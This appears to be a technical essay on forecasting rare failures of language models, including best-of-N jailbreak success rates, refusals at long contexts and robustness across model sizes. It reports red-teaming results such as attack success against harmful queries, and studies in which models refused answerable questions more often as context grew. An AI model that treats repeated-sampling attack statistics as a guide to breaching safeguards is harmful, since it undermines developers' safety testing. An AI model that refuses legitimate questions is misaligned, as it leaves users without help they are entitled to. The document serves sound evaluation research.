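This is the beta-binomial distribution. The forecaster chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then puts them into the formula for U(k). Each prompt enters the fit once, which avoids the dependence between points on the curve. A prompt with no successes in 50 attempts counts as evidence that p is small, without forcing the estimate to zero. The number of attempts can also differ between prompts.

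They use this flexibility to concentrate on resistant prompts, giving each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties by the fewest attempts. For a related estimator, they calculate that the best number of attempts to give a prompt with success probability p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), where k is the number of attempts being forecast. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts should concentrate on prompts with p near 0.0005.

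They tested the method on sets of 100 to 200 maths problems, programming problems and harmful prompts, using earlier data with 10,000 attempts on each. In the main comparison, each method used up to 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per problem for a set of 128, to forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts per problem, so R was about 13. The beta-binomial forecasts were the closest to the measured rates across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods, so their typical error was less than a third as large.

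The other methods were log-log regression and an earlier technique from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the estimated probabilities into bins before fitting a Beta distribution. The binned method put too much weight on very small probabilities and consistently underestimated success rates at large k. The regression often forecast success rates above 100%.

These impossible forecasts result partly from the choice of regression. Kazdan and colleagues write it as a line relating the logarithm of the success rate to log k, which can predict success rates above 100%. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues study applies to −log(success rate), so its predictions always stay below 100%. That power law would have been a harder baseline to beat. The comparison also combines two changes, since only the beta-binomial method used the adaptive allocation, and Kazdan and colleagues say they could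 not easily isolate the allocation's benefit on the real data.

A simulation separates the effect of the fitting method from that of how attempts are allocated. It used 64 problems, with p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and an average of four attempts per problem, to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts. With equal allocation, the typical error was 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the binned method. Adaptive allocation reduced these errors to 0.2 and 5 points. Most of the improvement came from the fitting method. However, the uniform distribution is a Beta distribution, so this test does not measure how well the beta-binomial fit works when p does not follow a Beta distribution.

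Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 attempts can't measure probabilities much below 0.0001, and that large developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. The method also assumes that p stays fixed, so it doesn't cover users who change their approach after each failure.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method on 159 harmful queries. They used 12 combinations of attack method, model and automated judge, and made 10,000 attempts per query in each. From these they drew 100 attempts per query, fitted the beta-binomial distribution and forecast the success rate after 1,000, so R = 10. Their main forecast takes only α from the fit and starts from the unsolved share observed after n attempts:

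U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α.

The beta-binomial forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points over the 12 combinations, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. The naive method estimates each query's p as its observed fraction of successes, then uses it to calculate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A query with one success in 100 attempts has an estimated p of 0.01, which makes success within 1,000 almost certain, while a query with no successes has an estimated p of zero. The naive forecast is therefore almost the same as the share of queries that had succeeded within 100 attempts, and its error is close to the average rise in that share between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The beta-binomial forecast predicted most of that rise, but the comparison doesn't show that it beats other ways of extrapolating.

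Most of the remaining errors were in the dangerous direction, with the forecast too low in nine combinations, too high in two and exact in one. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. A log-normal-type tail would make the forecasts too low, but other departures from the Beta distribution could too.

Absolute errors also look small when the success rate is close to 100%. In one combination, the forecast was 99.71% and the outcome was 99.97%, an error of only 0.26 points. But the forecast share of queries that would resist all 1,000 attempts was about ten times too high.

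The main test uses the same queries to fit the distribution and to measure the outcome, so it covers more attempts on familiar queries. Feng and colleagues also fitted the distribution to subsets of the queries and forecast the rate for the whole set. The mean error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 queries to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. They also derived an interval for the forecast from the uncertainty in α, assuming that the Beta distribution is correct.

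How well the assumed Beta distribution fit the data at 100 attempts was a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecast at 1,000. The observed counts were consistent with the distribution in nine of the 12 combinations, borderline in one and inconsistent in two. The forecast errors in the two inconsistent cases were only 0.5 and 2.3 points, while one of the consistent combinations had an error of 3.2 points.

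The fitted α also depends on the judge. For one model and attack method, it was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other, and the measured success rates after 1,000 attempts were about 98% and 88%. A judge's false alarms can also change the shape of the curve. At the false-alarm rate in the first section's example, one in 10,000, no prompt can have a measured p below 0.0001, so prompts whose true p is exactly zero would appear as a slow decline in the curve.

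### Different tails behind the same counts

The three curves in the earlier table nearly agree up to 100 attempts, but two different distributions can agree exactly over the tested range and still differ beyond it. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) explains that if a tester makes n attempts on each prompt, the counts can identify only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The unsolved share after more than n attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers. Statisticians usually fill in these missing averages by assuming a particular family of distributions, such as the Beta.

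Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, apply this result to repeated attempts. They construct a distribution concentrated on a limited number of values of p that produces exactly the same counts at 64 attempts as a uniform distribution, so testing more prompts with 64 attempts each cannot distinguish the two. After 10,000 attempts, however, the uniform distribution leaves about one prompt in 10,000 unsolved, while the other leaves a share roughly 10,000 times smaller.

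They also calculated how much this matters for real problems, using public data with 10,000 attempts each. For Llama-3-8B on 128 maths problems, the measured unsolved share after 1,000 attempts was 6.7%. Even with perfect knowledge of the counts at 16 attempts, it could have been anywhere from 0.09% to 16.8%. With perfect knowledge at 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. More attempts per problem can therefore help a lot, but a test with only 128 problems gives only an estimate of the counts. In simulated tests of that size with 16 attempts per problem, a simple method with guaranteed 95% coverage typically gave a range from almost zero to 42%. That method uses only the number of problems with no successes, so a better one could give a narrower range.

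Singh and Singh then fitted a beta-binomial distribution to the counts expected at 64 attempts and forecast the unsolved share after 1,000. They removed the noise that comes from having a limited number of problems, so the errors come almost entirely from the assumed shape. The measured values in the table include an extra half success and half failure in each problem's count, so that problems with no successes aren't treated as impossible.

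| Problems and model | Measured unsolved share (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Maths competition (MATH), Llama-3-8B | 6.6% (6.0–7.1%) | 8.7% |
| Maths competition (MATH), Llama-3-70B | 3.0% (2.7–3.4%) | 4.3% |
| School maths (GSM8K), Llama-3-70B | 0.21% (0.09–0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% (67.0–69.1%) | 72.3% |

Three of the four forecasts underestimated the success rate, as did most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts. The school maths forecast overestimated it, predicting an unsolved share about 200 times too small. Almost all of the actual unsolved share came from one problem with p = 0.0013, while every other problem had p above 0.2. A single Beta distribution fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to such an outlier. The error in the success rate was only 0.2 percentage points, but the forecast would badly mislead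 anyone interested in the problems that remain unsolved.

In the programming set, 87 of the 140 problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts. If all 87 are impossible, the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts is 71.3%, compared with 68.1% in the table. The data can't show whether all 87 are impossible, because a problem with p = 0.00001 would also have a 90% chance of no successes in 10,000 attempts.

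A mixture of several Beta distributions can describe more shapes than a single one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits such a mixture and chooses the number of components with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. In its tests on maths and science questions, the mixture forecast repeated success beyond the observed number of attempts better than direct estimates did. A mixture could represent the one hard school maths problem separately from the easy ones. But the component with the smallest α eventually determines how fast the unsolved share falls, and the early counts may contain little information about that component. Averaging several curves has a similar limit, because the early data may support them all almost equally.

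A good fit up to 100 attempts is evidence mainly about prompts whose chance of success per attempt, p, is above roughly 0.01. It supports a forecast for 200 attempts much better than one for 10,000. The longer forecast depends on prompts with p around 0.0001, and about 99% of those would show no successes in the 100 attempts used for the fit, so the estimate of how many such prompts exist comes almost entirely from the assumed curve.

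In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. This allocation is efficient if the Beta distribution is correct, but ten attempts per prompt provide little information for checking that assumption.

A developer can check further by continuing to test only the unsolved prompts. In the earlier example, about 55 of 150 prompts would remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Testing each of these until its first success, or up to 1,000 attempts in total, would take fewer than 50,000 more attempts. About 19 prompts would still be unsolved under the Beta curve, 10 under the log-normal-type curve and 25 under the curve with 10% at zero, with random variation of about three or four either way. This would probably distinguish the log-normal-type curve from the other two, but it might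 not distinguish the Beta curve from the curve with 10% at zero.

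## Holding out the longest contexts and the largest models

The forecasts tested so far extend to more queries or more attempts, but keep the model and the kind of input fixed. A developer may also want to know how a model will fail with contexts eight times longer than any tested, or how a model ten times larger will fail. Nobody has sampled those distributions, so even their common inputs are unknown.

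### Making the tail depend on a condition

Statisticians deal with this by letting the generalized Pareto distribution change with a condition c, such as the logarithm of the context length or of the number of parameters. The threshold u, scale σ and shape γ all become functions of c, and the formula for the tail quantile becomes

Q(n, given c) ≈ u(c) + (σ(c)/γ(c)) × [(n/n₀)^γ(c) − 1].

Engelke and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The forecaster first uses quantile regression to estimate u(c), the score that one input in n₀ exceeds at each value of c. The forecaster then fits σ(c) and γ(c), which may be linear or more flexible functions of c, to the amounts by which scores exceed this threshold.

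The most flexible functions are useful mainly between the tested conditions. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2026) lets all three parameters of the generalized extreme value distribution vary with the conditions, and estimates them with a random forest, an average of many decision trees. The forest gives most weight to observations that often fall into the same branches as the condition of interest. If context length is the only condition, every length beyond the longest tested falls into the same branches as the longest tested length, so the forest would forecast the same tail at a million tokens as at 128,000. To forecast a change, the forecaster has to choose an explicit curve for each parameter.

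That choice greatly affects the forecast. Suppose the first section's worked example describes contexts of 8,000 tokens, and each doubling of length adds 0.1 to the threshold, 0.009 to the scale and 0.02 to the shape parameter. The table shows how the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in 100,000 depends on which of these changes the forecaster includes.

| Parameters that change with length | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
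|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Threshold | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Threshold and scale | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Threshold, scale and shape | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The change in shape is the hardest to measure. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about (1 + γ)/√k. The top 1% of 10,000 inputs contains 100 scores, so the standard error is about 0.10, five times the change per doubling. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about a million inputs at every length. *Predicting Stock Market Crash with Bayesian Generalised Pareto Regression* (2025) therefore uses one shape parameter for all observations and lets only the scale vary. This makes the forecast less noisy, but in the example the forecast would be 0.40 instead of 0.63. A typical fit set would have too few scores to show that the shape changes.

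### The additional assumptions

A forecast for a new condition needs three assumptions that a forecast for rarer inputs doesn't:

- The curves for u, σ and γ continue beyond the tested range. No limit theorem supports this.
- The condition itself causes the trend. If the long test contexts are mostly code and the short ones mostly conversation, the apparent effect of length is partly an effect of subject.
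- The same threshold works everywhere. The top 1% of scores may follow a generalized Pareto distribution at 8,000 tokens but not at 128,000, where the model might cope with some inputs and lose track of others.

*Extreme Treatment Effect* (Bodik, 2024) studies the same problem in medicine and hydrology. One example is predicting the effect of a 25 mg dose of a drug when no patient has received more than 20 mg. Bodik says that any answer depends on strong assumptions that the data can't verify, and claims good performance only reasonably close to the observed values. The main application estimates how high a Swiss river would have risen on a day with 111 mm of rain if 120 mm had fallen instead. These forecasts have extrapolation ratios of 1.25 and 1.08, far smaller than those that AI developers need.

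The river also shows why a trend can change. The ground absorbs much of a light rain, while a larger share of a heavy rain runs straight into the river. A curve fitted to ordinary days would therefore be too flat.

Unlike a hydrologist, who cannot repeat a day with more rain, a developer can ask the same questions at every context length. This removes most of the differences in subject matter between shorter and longer contexts.

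### Four curves for longer prompts

The clearest comparison of curves for longer inputs comes from Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and its probability of giving the right continuation usually rises with the number of examples, t. They fitted four curves to this rise. Three of them describe −log p, where p is the probability of the right continuation:

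- a power law, C × t^(−α) plus a constant;
- a bounded power law, which replaces t with 1 + t/t₀ so that the curve stays finite when there are no examples;
- a logistic curve in log t, which levels off at both ends.

The fourth treats the model as uncertain which task it faces, and updates that belief by Bayes' theorem after each example. With two possible tasks, the formula is

p(t) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kt+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kt+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kt) + ρ₂P₂^(Kt)].

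P₁ is the probability of the right continuation if the model assigns probability 1 to the correct task, and P₂ is the probability of that continuation if it assigns probability 1 to the other task. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the probabilities it initially assigns to the two tasks, and K measures how much it learns from each example. As t grows, p(t) approaches the larger of P₁ and P₂.

For the main test, they trained small models on synthetic text from five known sources. They fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and forecast the other 95%, so R reached about 20. They repeated this with the first 10%, 20% and 50%. The table gives the root-mean-square error divided by the average measured probability, averaged over models of five depths.

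| Curve | Fit to all the data | Forecast from 5% | From 10% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0611 | 0.0354 | 0.0286 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0572 | 0.0356 | 0.0287 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 | 0.0288 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0439 | 0.0347 | 0.0295 |

The logistic curve fitted the full data best but came third when forecasting from 5%. The Bayesian curve forecast best, although it fitted worst. The fits differed by only about 4%, while the largest forecast error was more than twice the smallest, so weights based on fit alone would give hardly any extra weight to the curve that forecast better.

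The ranking also depends on the ratio. The power law predicted best from 10% of the data, and with 20% or more the four curves performed almost equally well. A backtest at R = 2 would have ranked the Bayesian curve last, by a trivial margin, and would not have revealed its lead at R = 20.

These results don't show that the Bayesian theory is right. The version in the table has 16 parameters for the five sources, because Arora and colleagues forced many of the probabilities to be equal. The original version, which has 31, fitted the full data almost as well as the logistic curve (0.0269), but its forecast error from 5% was 0.1820, the worst of all. The power law has 15 parameters and the other two curves have 20, so the curves with fewer parameters forecast better here. The extra shape parameter also made forecasts worse in the rainfall tests.

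### The missing end of the window

The same four curves fit real models about equally well. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, their average fitting errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The curves were fitted to all the data used, with no held-out forecast, so the evidence that the ranking reverses comes only from the synthetic models.

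The fits were also much worse for harmful requests. The Bayesian curve's error on them ranged from 0.19 to 1.21, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 on a test of common knowledge. An error above 1 means the typical miss was larger than the average probability.

These models had context windows of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens, and Arora and colleagues used only the first 90% of each window because many models degraded near the end. That is reasonable for a study of learning from examples, but it removes the region of most interest for forecasting long-context failures. All four curves level off towards a constant, so none can describe a model that learns steadily and then breaks down. Extending them past the 90% mark gives a forecast that the model will keep working.

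The forecast could be too high if the examples encourage a harmful behaviour and the model then loses the ability to follow them, but it will be too low if the failure is itself a loss of ability, such as forgetting an instruction from the start of the context.

The curves also describe average probabilities, not tail quantiles. Suppose a longer context raises the elicitation probability of one prompt in 1,000 from 0.01 to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. The average rises by less than 0.001, which would be too small to see in these fits, even though the worst prompt has become 90 times as likely to elicit the behavior.

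### Backtests up to 512,000 tokens

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models at much longer contexts, using a fictional reference work cut to lengths between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens. Some questions contained a false claim about the work, which the model was supposed to correct. The models rarely agreed with the claim, but as the context grew, they increasingly refused to answer these questions, saying for instance that they lacked information. On other questions, whose answers were not in the text, they never invented an answer in 5,760 attempts.

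These refusal rates allow a simple backtest. The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve in the logarithm of context length to the shorter contexts and extending it to the longer ones.

| Model | Longest context in the fit | Refusals there | Context forecast | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64,000 | 70% | 128,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen 27B | 64,000 | 12% | 128,000 | 25% | 36% |
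| Qwen 35B | 64,000 | 9% | 128,000 | 12% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 128,000 | 4% | 256,000 | 6% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 128,000 | 4% | 512,000 | 11% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 128,000 | 22% | 256,000 | 27% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 128,000 | 22% | 512,000 | 30% | 79% |

Six of the seven forecasts were too low, although R was only 2 or 4. The accurate forecast was for the model whose refusals had already risen steeply within the fit set. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates up to 64,000 tokens were all below 0.5%, so almost all the information about the rise came from one length.

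A different fitting rule gives very different forecasts for the same model. A logistic curve through only the last two points, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, predicts refusal rates of 31% at 256,000 and 82% at 512,000. The first is close to the measured 35%, but the second is more than three times the measured 25%. The rate fell between the two longest contexts, which a rising logistic curve can't reproduce.

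Each rate comes from only 20 questions, asked three times in each of four text formats, and the questions change with the length, so some of the ups and downs may come from differences in difficulty. Eliav also asked a fixed set of 20 questions at every length and reports that refusals still rose. But those questions concern facts in the first 2,000 tokens, so at the longest contexts they test only the beginning of the text.

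Eliav argues that refusals rise as a model approaches its own effective limit. Forecasting from the share of the window in use, instead of the number of tokens, would still miss large differences between models. When the text filled 26% to 36% of the window size that Eliav assumed, refusal rates ranged from 9% for Qwen 35B to 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effective limit is evidently not a fixed share of the stated limit, and a developer can find it only by running the long-context tests that the forecast was supposed to replace.

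On ordinary recall questions, accuracy at shorter contexts gives even less warning of failure at longer ones. All five models answered 98% to 100% of these questions correctly up to 64,000 tokens, so there was no trend to extrapolate. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 82% to 87% correctly in three of the text formats but only 38% in the fourth.

### Failure rates that reverse with length

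Some failure rates fall with context length and then rise. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) measured how often models invent answers about things that aren't in the documents they receive. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate was 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. A logistic curve through the first two rates predicts about 5.5% at 200,000 tokens, roughly a third of the measured rate, with R below 1.6. For GLM-4.6, the rate rose from 10.2% at 32,000 tokens to 78.6% at 200,000.

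A larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), covered 35 models. Fabrication increased with context length for most of them, but three fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Every model tested at 200,000 tokens had a fabrication rate of at least 10%. Both studies used only three lengths, so holding out the longest leaves two. A two-parameter curve passes exactly through two points, so the fit provides no evidence about whether the curve is suitable.

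Safety behaviour can change in opposite directions in different models as the context grows. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents refused harmful tasks at context lengths up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract says Grok's rate fell to 10%, but its results section says it fell to about half its initial level. A trend measured on one model would have predicted the wrong direction of change for the other.

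Two results show how extrapolating from shorter contexts could fail in a backtest. Grok 4 Fast's task performance fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so a curve fitted only up to 50,000 would have missed the drop. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, so a curve fitted only up to 200,000 would have wrongly predicted a further rise in refusals.

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because the agents also became worse at their tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmless ones fell by half. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals. A forecast of harmful completions therefore needs its own measurements at each length.

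### Forecasts for larger models

Scaling laws can accurately forecast the average loss of models larger than those used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to particle-physics models and then forecast the loss of five held-out models, the largest of which used 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. The fit used 136 combinations of model size and computation, with the best of several training runs for each.

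With very small models, the useful range can be shorter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted laws to repeated samples of 128 training runs, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude. Further out, their predictions depended mainly on the estimated floor, which varied widely between samples.

Success rates on specific tasks are harder to forecast because they can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise. This change of slope is called a break. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studies one in Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. Every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved 0.5% to 2% of a set of school maths problems, while the largest solved 25.9%.

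An ordinary S-shaped curve, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, underpredicted the largest model's score by 13 percentage points. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced R from 1,000 to 10, but the error was still 12 points. Forecasts can also be too high. For the Qwen2.5 family on competition maths, a curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. When both fitted scores are near zero, they barely constrain how steeply the curve rises.

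*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, a 2026 paper, recommends checking whether the errors of a fitted curve show a trend, which would indicate that the slope or floor is changing. This check can detect a break only if the break begins within the fit set.

Van Adrichem and colleagues get more information from the small models by making the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and increase this help in steps. Small models then score above zero. A single curve describes accuracy as a function of both the logarithm of model scale, C, and the amount of help, H:

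accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × s(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here, s is the logistic function, F is a floor, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shape. The β terms determine how much help compensates for a smaller model. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

With help from a stronger model, this method used models with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 points. The median error across the maths and expert-knowledge tests fell from 21 points to 4.3, and the error for the two-model Qwen2.5 forecast fell from 88 points to 3. A simpler version using only partial solutions beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. Those comparisons exclude families whose models all scored above zero on the original test, which would have given the ordinary curve more usable data.

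A similar method might help forecast dangerous failures if testers could make those failures easier to produce by measured amounts. Van Adrichem and colleagues haven't tested this on safety evaluations. Their method also assumes that a given amount of help has the same effect as a fixed increase in scale, which may not hold for a model trained to refuse.

### Robustness and model size

Results on robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause failures, don't agree on a trend with size. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the percentage of successful attacks follows

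141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

This line summarises the tested models, but it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and predicts −6% at 100 billion. The relationship must therefore bend before that, but the equation does not show where.

The trend with model size can depend on how resistance to attack is measured. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), attacks on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters succeeded at similar rates, but breaching the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation with one method and 2.8 times as much with another. A forecast based on success rates would therefore show much less benefit from size than one based on computation.

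The trend with model size can also reverse. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that scores the quality of answers. The version with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. A line through the two smaller models would have predicted further improvement at 8 billion, where R = 2.7.

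Three sizes are too few to establish either a trend or a reversal. If the results were pure noise, they would still rise or fall steadily with size one time in three, and the middle model would do best equally often. With five sizes, a steady trend would appear by chance about one time in 60.

Even with five model sizes, only three held-out forecasts are possible if each fit needs at least three sizes, and two of those forecasts are for the largest model. Fitting a curve with a break requires even more sizes, on both sides of the break.

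Random variation between training runs also affects forecast accuracy. In the Delphi experiments, the average forecast error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several training runs at most scales, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each scale. Developers usually release one model of each size, so outside testers can't average out this variation.

### Size and training change together

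The 8-billion-parameter answer-scoring model was built on Llama 3.1 and the two smaller ones on Llama 3.2, so the apparent reversal might come from the change of base model rather than the change in size.

Training can affect a model's refusals more than size does. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no relationship between the number of parameters and how often models refused its test prompts. Llama 8B was the most inclined to refuse and OLMo 7B the most inclined to comply, although they are almost the same size. The paper attributes such differences to developers' safety methods.

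Training can determine whether a trend with size exists. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that no scaling law described the robustness of ordinary document-search models well, but robustness followed one closely after the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks.

Suppose each new generation of models is ten times larger than the last and also receives more safety training. If size raises the log-odds of a failure by 0.8 per generation and the new training lowers them by 1.0, the measured trend is a fall of 0.2. We can't separate the two effects using past generations alone, because size and training always changed together. Extending the trend works only if the next generation brings the same increase in size and improvement in training. If the developer makes the next model ten times larger but leaves the safety training unchanged,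 the log-odds will rise by 0.8 instead of falling by 0.2 as forecast.

A developer can separate the effects by training several sizes with one recipe, as in the Delphi series, and holding out the largest. The resulting forecast applies to a larger model trained with the same recipe, including the same safety training, which developers often change between generations.

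## Averaging over competing curves

A backtest that holds out the longest contexts or the largest models may leave several plausible curves, but the developer still has to make one forecast. Developers usually pick one curve and report the uncertainty in its fitted parameters. That uncertainty covers how much the forecast would change if they fitted the same kind of curve to a new sample, but not the chance that the curve is the wrong kind.

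The omission can matter a great deal. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted a standard scaling law to small image classifiers that had trained many times on the same images. The law predicts loss as a fixed floor plus a power law in model size and a power law in the amount of data. For the runs that used the most compute, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.39. When they refitted the law to 200 resamples of the data used to fit it, this factor was between 1.388 and 1.397 in 95% of the refits. The fit was very stable but still wrong, because the law cannot represent overfitting.

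Bryant and Liu's own formula can represent overfitting, and it had the lowest error in 16 of 18 held-out comparisons. One of the two exceptions was on the same image data, when they held out the largest training sets instead of the runs that used the most compute. The best curve can therefore depend on which variable is extrapolated, even within one dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose three curves fit the test data acceptably and forecast failure probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per query. The developer gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

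| Curve | Weight | Failure probability | Expected failures in 10,000 queries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10⁻³ | 10 | over 99.9% |
| B | 0.3 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 63% |
| C | 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1% |
| Weighted average | | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 | 69% |

Averaging the base-10 logarithms instead gives 0.5 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−6) = −3.9, or a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is about a quarter of the average probability in the table. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

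The average of the probabilities, 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, is the chance that the next query fails, given that the developer doesn't know which curve is right. Multiplied by the number of queries, it gives the expected number of failures, so it suits decisions about total harm. The average of the logarithms minimises the expected squared error in orders of magnitude, so it suits a backtest that scores forecasts on that scale.

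To find the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 queries, the developer has to work out that chance under each curve and then average the results, which gives the correct answer of 69%. Neither average gives this answer. Putting 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives 99.5%.

An outlier also affects the two averages differently. Curve A supplies 94% of the average probability, so that average depends mostly on A and its weight. If curve C had forecast 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the average probability would hardly change, but the probability obtained by averaging logarithms would fall to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the developer averages logarithms, one very optimistic curve can therefore make a serious risk look small.

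The spread of the forecasts adds to the uncertainty. If curve k has weight w_k, a forecast m_k on the log scale and a standard error s_k of its own, then

total variance = Σ w_k s_k² + Σ w_k (m_k − m̄)², with m̄ = Σ w_k m_k.

The second sum, the between-curve variance, is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 2.1² = 1.29, which gives a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude. If each curve's own standard error is 0.3, the total standard deviation is about 1.2, four times what a developer would report after picking any one curve. A range of two standard errors around curve A would run from 0.00025 to 0.004 and exclude the forecasts of both other curves.

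### Three ways to set the weights

Bayesian model averaging weights each curve by the probability that it is the true one, given the data y:

w_k = p(y | M_k) P(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) P(M_j).

P(M_k) is the weight of curve k before the developer sees any data. The term p(y | M_k) is the probability of the data y under that curve, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. The method assumes that one of the candidate curves is true and that the priors are right.

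The weights depend heavily on the priors, which in practice are often arbitrary. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes the model's forecasts but cuts the model's weight to about a tenth.

Many forecasters avoid priors by giving curve k a weight w_k ∝ exp(−AIC_k/2), where AIC is −2 × log(maximum likelihood) + 2 × the number of parameters. These weights can be extreme. If two curves have the same number of parameters but one has a typical fitting error 4% larger than the other's, then with 100 independent points the better-fitting curve gets about 1.04¹⁰⁰, or 50, times the weight. When the points are not independent, as when they are success rates after different numbers of attempts, the data justify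 far less confidence than that.

Stacking ignores whether any curve is true and looks for the combination that predicts best. It chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ_i log [Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i)],

where p_k(y_i) is the probability density of result i under curve k, fitted without that result. Stacking assumes that the left-out results resemble the ones the developer wants to forecast, and that there are enough of them. For a tail forecast, the developer should therefore leave out everything beyond a cutoff instead of one point at a time.

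Held-out results at large ratios are scarce, though. The six context lengths in the earlier backtest allow only one forecast at R = 8. With a single held-out result, stacking gives all the weight to whichever curve assigned that result the highest density.

Equal weights set w_k = 1/K for K curves. They need no data and add no noise. Using them assumes that the developer has no reliable evidence for ranking the curves and that the list is balanced. For example, a list with three variants of a power law and one logistic curve would give the power law 75% of the weight. Bayesian model averaging has a similar weakness, because adding a copy of a candidate doubles that candidate's weight relative to the others. Adding a copy does not change the stacked forecast.

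### When no candidate is true

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is among the candidates, and M-open if it isn't and nobody can write it down. Forecasts of AI failures are nearly always M-open, because power laws and logistic curves are convenient descriptions rather than known mechanisms.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and eight candidate distributions with means 1 to 8, all with the correct variance. As the data grow, Bayesian model averaging shifts all its weight to the candidate with mean 3. If 200 observations average exactly 3.4, that candidate gets about 500 million times the weight of the one with mean 4. The between-curve variance then vanishes, even though every candidate is wrong.

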